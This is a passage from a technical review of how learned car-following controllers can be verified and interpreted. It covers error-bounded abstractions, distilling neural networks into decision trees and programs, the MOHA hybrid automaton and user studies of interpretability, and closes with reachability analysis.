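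Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, meaning how closely its commands match the original's on average over some set of test situations. A copy can have high fidelity without being sound. An automaton that allows any acceleration the car can physically produce, on the other hand, is a sound abstraction of every possible controller for that car, but it can have very low fidelity. It also allows the car to hit the leader, so nobody could prove it safe.

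### A copy that agrees on 99 percent of inputs

Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry, and its controller sets the speed directly from the gap $x$, which can be anything up to 100 m. The gap is then the only variable. An engineer fits a simple copy to the controller:

$$\dot{x} = h(x) = -0.1x$$

The car drives at 10 m/s when the gap is 100 m and at 1 m/s when it is 10 m. The gap after $t$ seconds is $x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-0.1t}$, which never reaches zero, so the copy is safe from every starting point.

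The original controller does exactly the same at gaps of 1 m or more. Below 1 m it stops slowing down and holds a speed of 0.1 m/s:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) = \begin{cases} -0.1x & \text{if } x \geq 1 \\ -0.1 & \text{if } x < 1 \end{cases}$$

The copy agrees with the original on 99 percent of gaps, and its average error over the whole range is 0.0005 m/s. Yet from a gap of 100 m, the original brings the car within 1 m of the lorry after 46 seconds, and the car hits the lorry 10 seconds later. Every run of the original ends in a collision, because it takes the car into the 1 percent of gaps where it fails.

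If the engineer compared the two at 100 random gaps, the chance of missing the difference would be 37 percent. More tests would soon find it here, but faults are harder to find when there are more variables. With five variables, a fault that covers a tenth of the range of each takes up only 0.001 percent of all situations.

### A bound on the worst error

A proof carries over to the original if the engineer knows the largest error and includes it in the simple model. Suppose that $|f(x) - h(x)| \leq \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in some region. The original flow can be written as

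$$\dot{x} = f(x) = h(x) + \big(f(x) - h(x)\big),$$

and the term in brackets always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Every run of the original therefore satisfies

$$\dot{x} \in h(x) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

for as long as it stays in the region. This is a flow with a range of rates, like the one for the leader who may brake at any rate up to 4 m/s². The error may change from moment to moment, and it does not matter how it changes.

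In the lorry example, the largest error is 0.1 m/s, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The abstraction then allows $\dot{x} = -0.1x - 0.1$, under which $x$ reaches zero. A check of the abstraction would report a possible collision, and in this case the original does collide.

Now suppose instead that the simple flow stops the car 5 m short of the lorry, with $h(x) = -0.1(x-5)$, and that the original again differs from it by at most 0.1 m/s. The fastest approach that the abstraction allows is

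$$\dot{x} = -0.1(x-5) - 0.1 = -0.1(x-4),$$

so a car that starts more than 4 m away never gets closer than 4 m. That holds for every controller within 0.1 m/s of $h$, whatever formula or network it contains.

If the engineer can only establish $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the abstraction allows $\dot{x} = -0.1(x+1)$, which leads to a collision. The original may still be safe, since the collision may come from the slack in the bound. The engineer then has to find a simple flow with a smaller error, which usually requires more modes.

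*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) proves the same result for any number of variables. It also allows the original to have its own disturbance of size up to $\delta$, in which case $f$ and $h$ must differ by at most $\varepsilon - \delta$. The paper assumes that the original acts continuously, so a controller that issues commands at intervals needs a further allowance for how much the situation changes between commands.

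In car following, only the follower's acceleration needs a bound, because the gap changes at the rate $u - v$ whatever the controller does. The errors Lin reports for MOHA cannot serve as $\varepsilon$, because they are averages over recorded situations, and $\varepsilon$ must be a maximum over all possible ones. No one can prove such a maximum, because there is no formula for a human driver to compare MOHA with. MOHA is therefore only a copy of the drivers it learned from. A proof about MOHA is useful because MOHA does the driving.

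### Neural abstractions

To use the bound, an engineer needs a simple flow $h$ and a proof that its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The traditional method divides the region into a grid and fits an affine flow in each cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially as the grid gets finer. Abate and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the divisions. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is affine on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. The network and the error range together are equivalent to a hybrid automaton with one affine mode per region.

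The procedure alternates between a learner, which fits the network to sample points of $f$, and a certifier, which searches the entire region for a point where the error is too large. The certifier is an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. If it finds a bad point, the learner adds that point and others near it to its samples and trains the network again. If it proves that there are none, the network and its error bound form a sound abstraction.

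Abate and colleagues tried this on six systems with known equations, including models of a jet engine, a steam governor and a water tank. The abstractions had between 6 and 32 modes, and SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets for affine hybrid automata, proved all six safe over short periods. They compared the method with Flow\*, a tool that works on nonlinear equations directly. Flow\* was about 165 times as fast on the jet engine and 3.5 times as fast on the steam governor. It produced no usable result for the other four, because its error grew too large on one and it could not handle the other three. At least two of those three contain terms, such as roots near zero, whose slope becomes infinite.

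The certifier took most of the time, and all the systems had few variables. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds two variants, one with constant rates of change in each mode and one with a nonlinear network that does not divide the region. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) removes the need for an SMT solver that can handle nonlinear formulas. It replaces $f$ locally by a linear approximation with a guaranteed bound on the remainder, then compares this approximation with the network using fast methods for bounding the network's output. This works for systems with up to seven variables and for considerably larger networks.

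### Distilling a network into a tree

The best-known methods for turning a trained network into a simple controller provide no such bound. They use distillation, in which a simple model learns to imitate the network approximately. The simple model is often a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation until it reaches a leaf with a command. In most trees, each test compares one variable with a threshold. A tree that controls a physical system amounts to a hybrid automaton with one mode per leaf. The command determines the flow, and the tests on the way to the leaf determine the region where the command applies. Unlike MOHA, a tree has no memory, so its mode depends only on the present situation.

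A copy trained only on the network's own driving tends to fail once it drives. It makes a small mistake, enters a situation the network never got into, and has no example to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), deals with this by letting the copy drive, recording what the network would have done in each situation the copy encounters, and retraining the copy on all the data so far.

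Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER. Their networks had learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Such training often yields an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward if the controller takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows the network from then on. VIPER gives each situation a weight,

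$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total if the controller follows the network from the start. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. If a mistake could cost 20 points in one situation and 0.1 in another, the tree sees the costly situation 200 times as often in training.

This made the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. The advantage depends on the task, though. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 percent less than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that such trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that they are not the best trees for their size.

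Bastani and colleagues then checked a tree for a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall. Both the network and a 31-node tree copied from it had perfect scores over 50 games. The researchers wrote the rules of the game and the tree as one set of linear conditions and used an SMT solver to determine whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. They found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers say they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

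They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top that leads to a safer move in the dangerous situations. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. This proof applies to the tree, so it is valuable only if the tree plays in place of the network.

Distillation can also copy a fault that the score does not reveal. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, and both the network and the tree distilled from it earned the maximum reward. Neither was stable in the control engineer's sense, which requires the pole to settle upright, because the reward required only that the pole not fall too far. To get a stable tree, they had to distill it from a controller based on conventional control theory instead of the network. They then proved stability for a small region around the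 upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

### A racing program and a parking program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a driving network into a short program. They trained the network in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with readings from 29 sensors. A person specified the program's general form, in which it chooses between several PID controllers. Each controller computes a command from the present error, the recent sum of errors and the latest change in the error. A search then filled in the conditions and constants to make the program imitate the network.

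One resulting program controls acceleration from the engine speed. If $e_k$ is the target engine speed minus the latest reading, the command is

$$3.97\,e_k + 0.01\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} e_i + 48.79\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

The controller has two modes that differ only in their target, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

On the easier of two tracks, the distilled program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network took 54.3. On the harder track, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds, 45 percent longer than the network. A program without switching was only 0.04 seconds slower than the distilled program on the easier track and 6 seconds slower on the harder one, so most of the performance came from the control law, not the modes. In the twelve hours allowed, a search that used only the network's own driving as examples did not find a program that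 could finish.

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property. The acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, and it stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings. They concede that the second bound is not very useful, because the simulator already limits commands to a narrower range. The proofs involve only the program and include no model of the car or the road, so they do not rule out leaving the track.

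The program finished all four tracks that neither it nor the network had trained on, while the network crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 km. A copy can thus do better than the original where the two disagree, which is another reason not to treat disagreement with the network as error.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, learned controllers that are closer to hybrid automata in form, because they remember which mode they are in. One of them drives a car out of a tight parking space:

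| Mode | What the car does | Condition for leaving the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives forward and to the left | The car in front is within 0.31 (go to mode 2), or the front is clear enough to leave (go to mode 3) |
| 2 | Reverses and turns to the right | The car behind is within 0.33 (return to mode 1) |
| 3 | Drives forward and to the right | The car is parallel to the lane (stop) |

The controller can repeat modes 1 and 2 as often as necessary, so it also works in spaces tighter than those it trained on.

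The teacher was a trajectory optimiser, not a network. It used the equations of motion to compute a good sequence of manoeuvres for each starting position. A second program then searched for a state machine that would produce similar sequences. The optimiser recomputed its manoeuvres to favour ones the state machine could reproduce, and the two steps alternated. Optimising the state machine directly, without the optimiser's sequences, gave poor results even on the training problems.

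Inala and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks, none of which needed more than four modes. In 1,000 simulated runs per task under conditions outside the training range, their controllers succeeded every time on four tasks. The other two tasks involved flying a quadcopter past obstacles, and some runs ended in collisions. Networks trained by reinforcement learning did well in training on most tasks but generalised poorly on four of the six. These results all come from simulation, and the method does not prove that a controller is safe. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) extends the idea by giving each mode a readable program instead of a simple command.

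*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) argues that tasks like these are a poor test of whether programs generalise better than networks, because networks can do as well on them after simple changes to the training, such as giving the network only the few inputs that the program uses. In the racing experiment, the acceleration program read two sensors, while the network read 29. An engineer can still check a simple controller, but the evidence that simple controllers also cope better with new situations is weaker than it first appeared.

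### Trees trained without a teacher

A simple controller can be trained directly, without imitating existing behaviour. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees by reinforcement learning. Each decision node tests one variable, and each leaf contains a linear control law with a limited number of inputs, much like a mode of MOHA.

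The usual training methods adjust a controller by small steps in the direction that increases the reward. They can't find that direction for a yes-or-no question in a decision tree, because moving the question's threshold slightly usually changes nothing. Earlier researchers therefore trained trees with gradual answers between yes and no, and rounded them afterwards. Paleja and colleagues use hard answers whenever the tree acts and treat them as gradual only when computing the adjustment, so an engineer inspects the same tree that earned the reward.

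Rounding off a tree after training can ruin its performance. In a simulated lane-keeping task, one such tree's average reward fell from 465 to −43,526 when rounding made the answer to each question yes or no and kept only the question's most important variable.

Paleja and colleagues tested their trees on four driving tasks. One is lane keeping, and in the other three the goal is to smooth simulated traffic by controlling a single car. The table compares one version of their trees, which has two inputs per leaf, to the largest network they trained and to trees distilled from that network. Higher rewards are better, and each value is an average over five training runs.

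| Controller | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |
| Tree distilled from the network's own driving | −359.0 | 123.2 | 503.2 | 831.1 |
| Tree distilled with DAgger | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Tree trained directly | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |

The directly trained trees had between 125 and 205 parameters, while the network had between about 69,000 and 83,000. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperform networks by 33 percent on the multi-lane ring. This figure comes from comparing their best tree with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters. Their best tree scored 3 percent higher than the best of the three networks, which had 3,266 parameters and scored 1,239.5.

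Distillation with DAgger also did better than the paper's emphasis on direct training might suggest. It gave the best result of any controller on the figure-of-eight, with 46 parameters, but was clearly worse at lane keeping. A developer putting a tree in the car can try both methods, since a proof about the tree holds however it was trained. The experiments measured reward and did not include a proof that any tree avoids collisions.

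### Copies of systems already in use

If the network has to stay in the car, a proof about a simple model of it carries over to the network only if the model's error is bounded. The 2025 paper on certified approximations makes some progress towards such bounds. It also applies its method to compressing neural networks, with a proven limit on how far the smaller network departs from the larger one. This combines distillation with the kind of guarantee that VIPER's trees lack.

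A certifier needs the original controller in a form that can be analysed, but an engineer often has only recordings of a finished product. Its software may be secret or may behave differently in use from its designers' description. Imane Lamrani, Ayan Banerjee and Sandeep Gupta address this case in *HyMn* (2018), a method that mines hybrid automata from the recorded inputs and outputs of digitally controlled physical systems. Such an automaton describes how the system actually ran, so engineers can compare it with the design.

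The mined automaton is still a copy of the real system, and recordings alone cannot bound its error in situations they do not contain. If a safety mode never came on during the recordings, the automaton will lack it and may collide where the real system would have braked. The automaton will also lack any dangerous mode that never came on. If the automaton collides, the engineer can check the result by recreating the situation on the real system. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the search for such failures falsification, and note that it gives weaker guarantees than verification. If the automaton is found to be safe, the engineer has no particular situation to recreate and still does not know whether the real system is safe.

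## What a person can read from a learned automaton

Lin and colleagues count interpretability among MOHA's main advantages. The word has no settled definition, and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in an essay on the subject, calls the concept "both important and slippery". At least three meanings matter for a controller:

- A person can step through the model, which means working out its output for a given input by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability.
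- Each part of the model has a meaning, so a person can say what a state, a threshold or a parameter stands for. Lipton's term is decomposability.
- A person can predict what the model will do in situations they have not worked through.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. The rules of chess are easy to apply and every piece has a clear role, but nobody can tell from the rules alone who will win a given position.

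Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found in *STL* that researchers who describe models in formal logic seem to call a model interpretable when most of its numbers stand for something and, sometimes, when it is not too large. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) argue in a follow-up with the same short title that people who have to decide whether a system does what they want need to be able to predict its behaviour.

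The machine-learning researcher Cynthia Rudin has argued that for important decisions people should use models that are interpretable in themselves, rather than explanations attached to a model nobody can read. Paleja and colleagues adopt this position for driving because an explanation may be inaccurate or hold only in some situations. A person who reads MOHA's equations is reading the controller itself, but the descriptions of its modes are explanations that its developers added after training.

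### The six modes and their descriptions

Lin interprets the automaton learned from the first I-80 recording as follows. The events are the symbols that dominate the loops within a mode.

| Mode | States | Events in the main loops | Lin's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All remaining states | None listed | Intermediate process and infrequent states |
| 2 | 17, 21 | b, g | Steady following at long distance |
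| 3 | 7, 13, 20 | None listed | Intermediate process |
| 4 | 4, 9, 10, 14 | h, i | Steady following at medium distance |
| 5 | 15, 19 | None listed | Intermediate process |
| 6 | 1, 2, 6, 11, 12, 16 | c, d, j | Steady following at short distance |

The loop that Lin explains most fully is in mode 6. It runs through states 1, 6, 11 and 16 and back to 1, on events d, j, c and j. At the centre of region d the leader is pulling away at 4.8 m/s, at the centre of j the two speeds are almost equal, and at the centre of c the follower is closing at 2.9 m/s. The gaps at these centres are 10 to 16 m. Lin interprets the loop as a driver staying close to the leader and repeatedly correcting the speed difference towards zero.

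One of his recorded examples fits this well. Over about 30 seconds of slow traffic, the car spent 27 seconds in region j and moved into d or c five times, for 0.2 to 1.2 seconds each time. However, these corrections are small only relative to the coarse regions that the alphabet's symbols represent. For a follower at 5 m/s with a gap of 13 m, region j includes every relative speed from −2.3 to +2.3 m/s, so the symbols do not record adjustments within that range.

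Modes 3 and 5 connect the steady modes. In another recorded journey, the follower begins in mode 6, close behind the leader. The leader speeds up and the gap widens, which puts the follower in mode 5. The follower then accelerates and closes in (mode 3), and settles at a medium distance (mode 4).

State 15, in mode 5, shows what timing adds. There, RTI+ split event i into two transitions, according to whether a car had spent more than 3.7 seconds in region h. A car enters this state from state 6 when the leader has pulled away to about 24 m, and leaves by one of the two transitions if it then starts to close in. The data contain 357 cases of the quick transition and 388 of the slow one. Lin interprets the delay as the time the driver needs to notice that the gap has grown and begin catching up.

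In Lin's diagram, the quick exit appears to lead to state 4 and the slow one to state 14. Both states belong to mode 4, so the same law controls the car after either exit. The delay can affect the acceleration only if the paths from the two states later lead to different modes.

### From structure to readability

Hurley and colleagues note that papers almost never explain why a formal structure should make a model readable. For MOHA, the argument would have to go roughly like this:

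1. The model is small enough for a person to work through.
2. Its parts correspond to things that happen in traffic.
3. The model that the person reads is the one that drives the car.
4. Someone who understands the parts can work out what the whole will do.

If all four hold, a person can judge the controller by reading it. Each is partly true of MOHA.

### Working through MOHA by hand

A person with a calculator can work out a single MOHA decision, from finding the symbol to applying the law, in a few minutes. Doing the same for a network with 70,000 weights would take weeks.

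But MOHA makes ten decisions per second, so the half-minute example above contains about 300. The symbol changes at only nine of them, so a person can trace the sequence of states quite easily. Tracing the car's motion is much more work, because each acceleration changes the next situation.

MOHA's memory is another obstacle for the reader. A snapshot of the road does not determine the mode, so the reader also needs the sequence of events since the car began following and, for some transitions, their timing. Timing matters for few transitions, even though this is a timed automaton, because 34 of the 39 arrows in Lin's diagram accept any delay found in the data.

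The tree controllers of Paleja and colleagues have no memory, which makes them easier to step through. One of them, a tree with eight leaves, lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is above zero, then the main engine's command is 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. A person can check this rule in seconds. Paleja and colleagues say that larger trees would be difficult for ordinary users, although experts could still verify them and read parts of them. They add that the relationship between a tree's size and its interpretability is unclear.

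### Whether the descriptions fit

MOHA's symbols have precise meanings, so a reader can check Lin's descriptions against his table of centres. The descriptions of two of the three steady modes do not match the table well.

The main loop of mode 4 alternates between h and i. At the centre of h, the follower drives at 8.4 m/s and the leader at 10.9 m/s. At the centre of i, the follower drives at 10.1 m/s and the leader, 24.5 m ahead, at 3.1 m/s. If neither changed speed, they would collide in 3.5 seconds. Lin describes the move from h to i as speeding up to catch up, but the follower's speed differs by only 1.7 m/s between the two centres, while the leader's differs by 7.8 m/s. The move looks more like the leader braking in stop-and-go traffic.

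The loop of mode 2 is similar. Its two centres have relative speeds of +3.0 and −9.7 m/s, and the second leaves 4.1 seconds to a collision.

A centre is an average over many cars, and a car only has to cross the boundary between two regions to produce an event. Near the centres of h and i, that boundary lies at a relative speed of about −2.3 m/s, so a car could alternate between the two regions with modest changes of speed. But it would then be closing in on the car ahead at around 2 m/s, which is not steady following either. A car that held a steady gap of 24 m would stay in region h and produce no events.

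These mismatches do not make MOHA a worse controller, because it never uses the descriptions. They also show an advantage of readable parts, since an ordinary neural network has no table of centres against which a reader could check its developers' account. But someone who trusted the description "steady following" would not expect mode 4 to include a car 3.5 seconds from a collision. The developers wrote the descriptions after learning the model, and they report no test of whether other readers would describe the modes the same way or understand them correctly.

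Lin barely describes mode 1. The table has names for 17 of the 34 states, and the other 17, except the initial state, all belong to mode 1. They share one car-following law, although Lin describes them only as intermediate or infrequent.

Lin and colleagues set out to model how a driver changes behaviour over time, but they pool the data of thousands of drivers. If half the drivers in some situation brake at 2 m/s² and the others coast, a law fitted to all of them will prescribe braking at about 1 m/s², which none of them did. Pooling also makes the 3.7-second threshold at state 15 hard to interpret. It could equally separate attentive moments from inattentive ones, attentive people from inattentive people, or leaders that brake early from leaders that brake late. RTI+ requires only that the split make the data significantly more probable. A controller does not need to resemble any particular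 person, but because the data are pooled, stories about what "the driver" notices or intends are not reliable descriptions of the automaton.

### What the diagram leaves out

The published diagram shows 21 of the automaton's 34 states. Lin left out the rare ones to make the diagram easier to interpret, so it only approximates the controller.

This is a serious omission because collisions are rare, and a cut based on frequency removes rare events first. Lin's own example of a removed event is e, which is harmless, with a gap of 204 m at its centre. No arrow in the diagram has the symbol a, e or f, the three regions with the largest gaps, so a reader cannot use the diagram to follow a car that approaches a queue from far away.

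Other omissions are more worrying. Three arrows have time guards that begin at 0.3, 1.2 and 2.3 seconds. RTI+ creates such guards only by splitting the full range of delays, so each arrow must have had a counterpart for shorter delays, and those counterparts are missing from the picture. Two of the three arrows concern event c, in which the follower is closing in at a gap of about 16 m, so their missing counterparts are for cars that got into this situation unusually fast. Some of these cases may be only flickers across a boundary, but a safety engineer would also most want to see sudden changes.

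Lin could answer this objection by printing the whole automaton, since its 34 states would fit in a table, though not in a legible drawing. A second discrepancy would remain, because he interprets an automaton learned from the entire recording but measured the accuracy of one learned from 80 percent of it. He warns that the two may differ in their settings, including the number of clusters. A developer who wanted to understand the controller in the car would have to repeat the interpretation for that controller's automaton.

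Even a complete diagram would not show every dangerous situation. A follower driving at 8 m/s, 2 m behind the leader and closing in at 5 m/s, is 0.4 seconds from a collision. The nearest centre is j, the symbol for calm driving in a slow queue, so the diagram does not distinguish this near-collision from the most ordinary situation in the data.

The reader has to use the law of the current mode to work out what the car would do. With the parameters that Lin, Verwer and Dolan report for one fitted mode, Helly's law gives a braking rate of 0.32 m/s² here. Even if the leader held its speed, the follower would need to brake at more than 6 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Anyone can do this calculation from the equation, but they have to think of the situation first.

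### Whether people can predict behaviour from a formal model

The last step of the argument claims that a person who understands the parts can predict the whole. Siu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the literature on temporal logic, a notation for stating conditions over time, such as "between seconds 5 and 10, the robot stays out of zone A". They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such formulas interpretable, but none had tested this on people other than the authors.

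They therefore ran an experiment with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag, played on a grid against opponents who never moved, and a specification, which was a set of conditions that limited how the blue team could move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the conditions would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet them. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60, half of which were valid, meaning that blue would always win.

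Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, whereas answering "valid" to every question would have averaged 50 percent. They did well on valid specifications, but when blue could lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there, which is a dangerous habit in safety checking.

Participants preferred specifications in English, but neither English nor a decision tree made their answers significantly more accurate than the raw formula did. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28), but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

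Hurley and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw paths that met the conditions before answering, and a program checked the paths for one of these groups.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
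|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50 percent. About a third of the unchecked paths did not meet their required conditions. Hurley and colleagues conclude that accuracy at this level would be unacceptable for most real systems.

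These results concern temporal-logic formulas, so they do not carry over directly to automata. A formula states what must hold of an entire run, and the reader has to imagine the runs. An automaton produces a run step by step, which should make any single run easier to follow. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues reanalysed gives some indirect support for this. In it, people with some training judged whether one given run satisfied a formula. They did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, although their training and the choice of only two answers may explain part of the difference.

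However, judging whether a car-following controller is safe means considering every run, as in the capture-the-flag task. It is also harder than that task because the leader moves and the quantities are continuous. Another earlier study, of students in a course on formal specification, suggests that knowing what the parts of a specification mean is easier than working out what follows from them. The students identified symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, but were right about logical implications only 79 percent of the time and about incomplete operations 63 percent of the time.

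Direct evidence about readable controllers is scarce. In their 2022 paper, Paleja and colleagues describe their trees as interpretable but report no user study, though they planned one on whether people can simulate and verify them. Paleja later co-authored the sceptical follow-up with Hurley.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two kinds of summary of how a team of robots divides its work. Participants used both, and answered more questions correctly with a summary designed to show how the robots cooperate than with one that resembled a flowchart. Their ratings showed only a limited preference for the cooperation summary, possibly because flowcharts were familiar. The layout of a diagram can therefore affect how well readers answer specific questions, and their preferences are a poor guide to which layout works.

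In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations of a program's decisions. For each explanation, 75 percent said it made sense immediately. They were asked only whether the explanations made sense, so their answers do not show whether they could have predicted the program's next decision. Hurley and colleagues cite a review of such experiments in which people performed very poorly even when they reported greater understanding.

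None of these studies gave people a hybrid automaton to read. The evidence so far supports using MOHA's structure to trace a particular run or to spot something odd in a mode or an equation, but it gives little reason to trust a person who judges the automaton safe after reading it.

Some of Hurley's participants found a better way to read the model. One imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and asked whether it could reach the goal only once getting caught seemed impossible. This is a search for the worst run the model allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search this way, or having a program find such cases and show them to the reader.

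## How safety is checked, and for which automata it can be decided

A program can search for the worst run by simulation, but each simulation starts from one speed and gap, and the automaton permits infinitely many. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of situations at once to compute the reachable set, which contains every situation the system can get into from its permitted starting points, whatever the leader does within its limits. If the reachable set does not overlap the collision set (all situations with a gap of zero or less), no run ends in a collision.

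Lin describes the computation as a loop, which goes roughly like this:

1. The program starts with the set of permitted starting situations in some mode.
2. It computes every situation that the mode's flow can produce within a short time step and discards those that violate the invariant.
3. It checks whether the new set overlaps with the collision set.
4. For each guard, it takes the part of the set that satisfies the guard, applies the reset, and uses the result as a starting set for the next mode.
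5. It returns to step 2 with all the new sets.

If the program finds no collision, the loop can end at a time limit set by the user, in which case the result holds only up to that limit. It can also end when a round produces only situations the program has already covered. Later rounds would then add nothing new, so the result holds for all time.

### One step by hand

In the highway settings that Lin and colleagues use to check MOHA, both cars start at between 22 and 33 m/s (about 80 to 120 km/h) and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Suppose the follower brakes this hard for one second. If it starts at speed $v_0$, then after $t$ seconds its speed and the distance it has covered are

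$$v = v_0 - 4t, \qquad d = v_0 t - 2t^2.$$

After one second the speed is $v_0 - 4$, which lies between 18 and 29 m/s, and the distance is $v_0 - 2$, which lies between 20 and 31 m. A car that started faster is still faster and has gone further, so the true set of states is a line segment on which $d = v + 2$.

The most compact way to store a set is as one range for each variable, which gives the box $18 \leq v \leq 29$ and $20 \leq d \leq 31$. This box contains the whole segment, but it also contains impossible pairs, such as a speed of 29 m/s with a distance of 20 m, because a car still travelling at 29 m/s must have started at 33 m/s and covered 31 m.

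Guards can carry this error into the next mode. Suppose the controller may stop braking once the speed is 20 m/s or less. On the true segment, cars that satisfy this guard at the end of the second have covered 20 to 22 m. In the box, they have covered 20 to 31 m, so the next mode starts with some cars up to 9 m further along than any real car could be.

The program must also cover the times between the start and the end of the step. Joining the two sets with straight lines misses some of the situations in between. After half a second, the fastest car is travelling at 31 m/s and has covered 16 m, but the straight line between its first and last situations gives only 15.5 m at that speed. Programs therefore push the boundary outwards, which Lin calls "bloating", until no intermediate situation can lie outside it. Half a metre is enough in this example.

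The set is wider when the leader's braking can vary. If the leader starts at 25 m/s and may brake at any rate up to 4 m/s², after one second its speed is between 21 and 25 m/s and it has travelled 23 to 25 m. The program adds this spread again at every step, so it also accounts for leaders that change their braking from moment to moment.

### Over-approximation and false alarms

The box is an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If the box contains no collision, the answer "safe" can be trusted, as with a sound abstraction. If it does contain one, the answer is only "not shown safe", which may be a false alarm because the collision may lie only in the part that the approximation added.

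For example, two cars might be driving 10 m apart at the same speed, somewhere between 22 and 33 m/s, when both brake at 4 m/s² for one second. The gap stays at 10 m. But a program that stores one range per variable cannot record that the speeds are equal. It calculates that each car travels between 20 and 31 m, so the gap could be as small as $10 + 20 - 31 = -1$ m, and it reports a possible collision.

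One remedy is to split the starting set. If the program handles speeds of 22 to 27.5 m/s and 27.5 to 33 m/s separately, the distances in each half differ by at most 5.5 m. The gap is then at least 4.5 m, and the false alarm disappears. Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation, though, since dividing the ranges of three variables into ten parts each gives 1,000 boxes.

The program can also store limits on combinations of variables. In this example, it could store a range for the leader's distance minus the follower's, which is zero. For a single braking car, the range of $d - v$ contains only 2, and storing it reduces the box to the true segment. With $n$ variables, a box has $2n$ limits. Adding limits on the sum and difference of every pair brings the total to $2n^2$, which is 18 for three variables and 20,000 for a hundred.

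Small errors can add up over many steps. The exact set tends to gain corners at each step, so programs keep replacing it with a simpler shape that contains it. If each replacement made the set 1 percent wider, it would be 2.7 times as wide after 100 steps. As a remedy for this "wrapping effect", Lin describes computing every set from the original starting set rather than from the simplified set of the previous step.

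An engineer who gets the answer "not shown safe" can therefore try again with smaller steps, smaller starting sets or more limits. The engineer can also simulate runs that seem to lead to the reported collision. If one of them ends in a crash, the automaton is unsafe and no refinement of the analysis will change that.

### How the automaton's structure helps

An automaton has finitely many modes and switches, so at each step the program can check every switch out of the current mode. In MOHA, each guard on speed, gap and relative speed is a set of linear inequalities. If the current set of states is also defined by linear inequalities, the program can intersect it with a guard by combining their inequalities. Standard methods can quickly determine whether the combined inequalities have a solution.

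Affine flows are convenient because their solution is known. If $\dot{x} = Ax + b$, then

$$x(t) = e^{At}x(0) + \int_0^t e^{A(t-s)}\,b\,ds,$$

where $e^{At}$ is a matrix that depends on the time but not on the starting point. The same formula moves every point of the set, and it keeps straight lines straight. The program therefore only has to move the corners. In the braking example, it would compute what happens from 22 m/s and from 33 m/s, and all the other speeds would fall in between. A nonlinear flow can bend the set, so its corners no longer determine its shape.

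The number of sets can grow very quickly, because a set that lies across several guards leads to several new sets, each in its own mode. Three possible switches at each of ten successive moments give 59,049 sequences of modes. Programs can reduce the number by merging sets that are in the same mode, but the simple shape that replaces them also includes the space between them.

### Where an exact answer is possible

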